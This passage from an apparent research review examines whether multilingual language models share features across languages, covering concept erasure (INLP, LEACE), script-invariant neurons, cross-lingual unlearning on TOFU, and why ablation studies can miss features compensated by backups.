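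If the languages shared a single gender feature, removing it in one language should have removed it in all three. Gonen and colleagues ran 100 steps of INLP in each language, applied the result to every language, and measured how well a linear classifier could then predict gender:

| Texts | No removal | Removal learned in English | Removal learned in French | Removal learned in Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
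| English | 99.3% | 53.7% | 97.6% | 98.1% |
| French | 97.8% | 95.1% | 71.4% | 94.9% |
| Spanish | 85.7% | 82.8% | 82.6% | 72.5% |

The removal reduced accuracy within a language to the level of always guessing the more common gender (54% for English and over 70% for the other two languages), but it had almost no effect across languages.

The successive INLP directions explain both results. The first English and French directions had a cosine similarity of 0.78, the second pair 0.60 and the third pair 0.45. The average similarity between an English and a French direction was only 0.04. The languages shared the few most informative directions, and a probe needs only one good direction to transfer. But to erase gender, INLP has to find every direction that carries it, and most of these were specific to one language.

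Brinkmann and colleagues' result is compatible with this, because ablating the shared units would disable a probe that relies on them even if language-specific units still carried enough information to train a new one. Gonen and colleagues did not test the model's own predictions either, so we don't know whether multilingual BERT used the shared directions, the language-specific ones or both.

INLP also made predictions of a person's profession less accurate. When Gonen and colleagues learned and tested the removal in the same language, accuracy fell from 79.9% to 78.1% for English, but from 57.8% to 51.8% for Spanish. Some of this loss may have been unavoidable, because gender and profession are correlated in the biographies.

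### Erasing the language itself

Researchers can also erase information about language from the vectors and test whether the shared content becomes easier to use. This can work very well in embedding models. Fan and colleagues applied LEACE to the vectors of documents in several languages, then searched for the document about the same event in another language. In one case, the share of searches whose first result was correct rose from 0.18 to 0.83.

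Punglia and colleagues tried to remove language information from the activations of four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Using mathematics problems in eleven languages, they estimated the language subspace in two ways, from each language's average activation and from the differences between translations of the same problem. They then removed the subspace at one layer and trained a probe to identify the language.

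The result depended on whether the probe was trained before or after the removal. At the middle layers examined most closely, removing ten directions based on the averages lowered an existing probe's accuracy from nearly perfect to between 24% and 36% in three of the four models. In the fourth, it stayed at about 95%. A probe trained after the removal identified the language more than 99.7% of the time in all four models, whatever the layer or the number of directions. Testing only existing probes in the first three models would have wrongly suggested that most of the language information was gone.

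The existing probes were also a poor test of whether the subspace was specific to language. Removing the directions of greatest variance, which Punglia and colleagues found without language labels, disrupted these probes too, although removing ten random directions did not.

Punglia and colleagues then edited the language component while Qwen2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, solved the problems. The standard version of this intervention weakens the component in the middle layers, where it might interfere with reasoning, and strengthens it again near the output. They counted how often the answer was correct, how often it was in the language of the problem, and how often it was both:

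| Edit | Correct | Right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 99.8% | 62.6% |
| Ten directions, half strength | 65.8% | 80.6% | 53.8% |
| One direction, full strength | 64.5% | 99.3% | 64.2% |

The edit with the highest accuracy made the model answer in the wrong language about a fifth of the time. Changing only the prompt had a similar effect. When Punglia and colleagues replaced the worked examples with Chinese ones, accuracy rose by 3.4 points across nine other languages, but the share of answers in the right language fell by 95 points. So the higher accuracy doesn't show that language information had been interfering with reasoning, because the model may just be better at mathematics in Chinese or English.

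Editing a single direction raised the share of answers that met both conditions by 1.6 points, although slightly fewer answers were in the right language. This edit was also the best of 37 versions, so the gain could be partly luck. None of the removals eliminated all language information from the activations, so the experiment can't show whether the models need that information in their middle layers.

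### Neurons that survive a change of script

Verma and colleagues compared what probes can read from a group of neurons with the effect of disabling them. These neurons again respond mainly to one or a few languages, so the results bear only indirectly on features for concepts such as BOOK. The researchers grouped the neurons by whether each stayed this selective when the text was converted to Latin letters or when the words in each sentence were shuffled.

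In the two smallest models, the neurons that survived the change of script were the best predictors of linguistic properties, such as a language's family and syntax. Neurons that survived a shuffle had no such advantage. The advantage for script is somewhat uncertain, because each probe had only one data point per language and the scores count only the best-predicted property of each type.

To test whether the model needs the neurons, Verma and colleagues measured how much disabling them changed the model's perplexity. A ratio of 2 means that perplexity doubled. For the script groups, they replaced each neuron's activity on Hindi text with its average on English text. For the word-order groups, they set the activity to zero. The results for Hindi were:

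| Hindi neurons | Llama, 1 billion | Llama, 8 billion | Gemma, 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive the change of script | 1.05 | 1.06 | 2.23 |
| Only in the native script | 0.31 | 7.74 | 0.68 |
| Survive shuffling | 2.79 | 4.35 | 1.11 |
| Only in the original word order | 1.08 | 0.86 | 0.40 |

In the smaller Llama model, the script-invariant neurons had the most readable information about language structure, but replacing them hardly changed the perplexity. The effect was equally small in the larger Llama model. Replacing the neurons tied to the native script had large effects in both models. The resulting perplexity ratio of 0.31 in the smaller model does not mean that the model improved, because it often switched to English, which is easier for it to predict. The pattern did not hold in Gemma, where replacing the script-invariant neurons more than doubled the perplexity.

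The abstract concludes that generation depends most on neurons that are invariant to surface changes. This fits the shuffling results for the Llama models but not their script results. The appendix summary comes closer to the opposite view, that neurons tied to script matter most and the others are unimportant. Both can be true of the same data because surviving a shuffle is a weak form of invariance. Shuffling keeps every word and letter, so a neuron that responds to Devanagari, the Hindi script, easily survives it. Disabling the neurons that survived shuffling also made the models mix Devanagari and Latin letters within a single word, which suggests that these neurons help keep the script consistent.

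The size of the effects is uncertain. The two pairs of groups received different treatments, so their ratios are not directly comparable. In Gemma, setting random neurons to zero changed perplexity by as much as a factor of six. The reported changes also imply that the intact 1-billion-parameter Llama model had a perplexity of over 2,000 on English, far above that expected for ordinary sentences.

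### Forgetting a fact in one language

Machine unlearning, which aims to make a model forget specific information by changing its weights, offers another kind of evidence. If languages share the components that store a fact, making the model forget it in English should make it forget it in French too. Two studies from January 2026 tested this with translations of TOFU, a set of questions about fictional authors. Since the authors are fictional, a model's information about them can come only from the experimenters' training data.

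Dehghanpour Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, concluded that forgetting stays mostly in the language used for unlearning. After they removed facts in English, the model gave a wrong answer when asked in English which prize a writer had won, but still correctly named the Prix Goncourt when asked in French. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, also found that most unlearning methods failed across languages. But one method succeeded, and they concluded that languages share a subspace of the model's weights.

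| | Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues | Lizzo and Heck |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Aya Expanse, 8 billion parameters | several from the Llama, Mistral and Aya families |
| Languages | ten | five, two of them also in Latin letters |
| Facts to forget | 1% of the authors | 10% of the authors |
| Measure | fall in the probability of the right answer | statistical test with a pass mark |

The choice of method probably explains most of the disagreement. Both studies tried gradient difference, which trains the model to do worse on the facts to be forgotten and better on the rest, and negative preference optimisation, which penalises the unwanted answers. Neither found reliable transfer with these methods. Lizzo and Heck succeeded with their own method, UNLEARN, which identifies a small subspace of the weights associated with the facts, separates it from what other tasks need, and removes it.

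The choice of models is a less likely explanation, since both studies included a model from the Aya family. It may still matter, because Lizzo and Heck found better transfer in newer models, such as Llama 4, than in older ones, such as Llama 3.

The results also depend on how forgetting is measured. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues describe the effects as localised, but some of their figures show substantial transfer. With one method, unlearning in English reduced the probability of the right answer in Russian to 0.38 of its earlier value, and unlearning in Russian reduced it in English to 0.20. A pass-or-fail test could count such partial forgetting as a failure. Lizzo and Heck's pass mark is a p-value above 0.1. They describe the test as a comparison with the original model, but a high p-value would then mean that nothing had changed. TOFU compares the unlearned model with one that never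 learned the facts, so a high value is a sign of success.

Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues first taught the model the facts in all ten languages, so it may also have stored the French version of a fact separately from the English one. A better test of shared storage would use a model that learned a fact only in English and can then state it in French.

The same study found much more transfer for stereotypes, which the model had not learned from the experiment's own translations. When the researchers trained the model in English to choose "Unknown" over stereotypical answers to multiple-choice questions, it chose fewer stereotypes in all the languages they tested. However, it may have learned generally to choose "Unknown" for such questions while keeping the stereotypical associations.

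Erasure that appears to transfer between languages can also result from general damage to the model. After Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues removed facts in French, the model got a question about a prize wrong in English as well, but its French answer was a garbled name repeated many times. In languages where the model forgot more of the targeted facts, it generally also forgot more of the facts it was supposed to keep.

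Lizzo and Heck report that removing the shared subspace harmed every language, while removing a language-specific part mainly harmed one. Gonen and colleagues found a similar mixture of shared and language-specific directions, but in activations rather than weights. Changing the weights alters the computation for every text and can affect many features at once. Unlearning can therefore suggest that languages share some storage, but it can't show that the output depends on a particular invariant feature.

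### Why a feature can matter even if its removal changes nothing

Suppose a model has two features for BOOK, and each adds 3 to the score for "book". The only other possible answer is "lemon", which has a score of 1. With both features, "book" leads by 5 and has a probability of 99.3%. With one feature ablated, it leads by 2 and its probability is still 88.1%. Without either feature, it trails by 1 and its probability falls to 26.9%. A researcher who ablates one feature at a time and counts changed answers would conclude that neither matters. The log odds are more informative, because they fall from 5 to 2 when either feature is ablated alone.

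Self-repair, in which a backup takes over from a disabled component, is harder to detect. Suppose the main component adds 1 to the score for "book", and the backup adds 0.7 times whatever is missing, so it adds nothing in the intact model. Ablating the main component makes the backup add 0.7, so the score falls by only 0.3, even though the main component had supplied the whole score. Ablating only the backup changes nothing. Even the log odds would understate the main component's role.

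Features shared across languages may be especially prone to this problem. A model could have a shared BOOK feature and a separate BOOK feature for French. If the French feature can produce "livre" by itself, ablating the shared feature will barely affect French answers, even if the intact model relies on the shared one. Gonen and colleagues' results show that a model can contain both kinds of information about one concept, but not that it uses either as a backup for the other.

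If ablating a feature has no effect, that is better evidence that the feature is irrelevant when new probes, including non-linear ones, can't find the concept afterward and later layers can't recover it from other positions. A large effect is easier to interpret, but researchers still need to compare it with the effects of other removals of the same size and check that unrelated abilities survive.

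For BOOK, a researcher could ablate the shared feature, the French feature and then both. If only the joint ablation stops the model from outputting "livre", either feature is enough by itself. To find out which one the intact model uses, the researcher could ablate the shared feature while holding all later components except the final output at their original values, so that no backup can compensate. In the self-repair example, this would show the main component's full contribution of 1. But it would miss any contribution that the shared feature normally makes through those later components, so the ordinary ablation is still needed.
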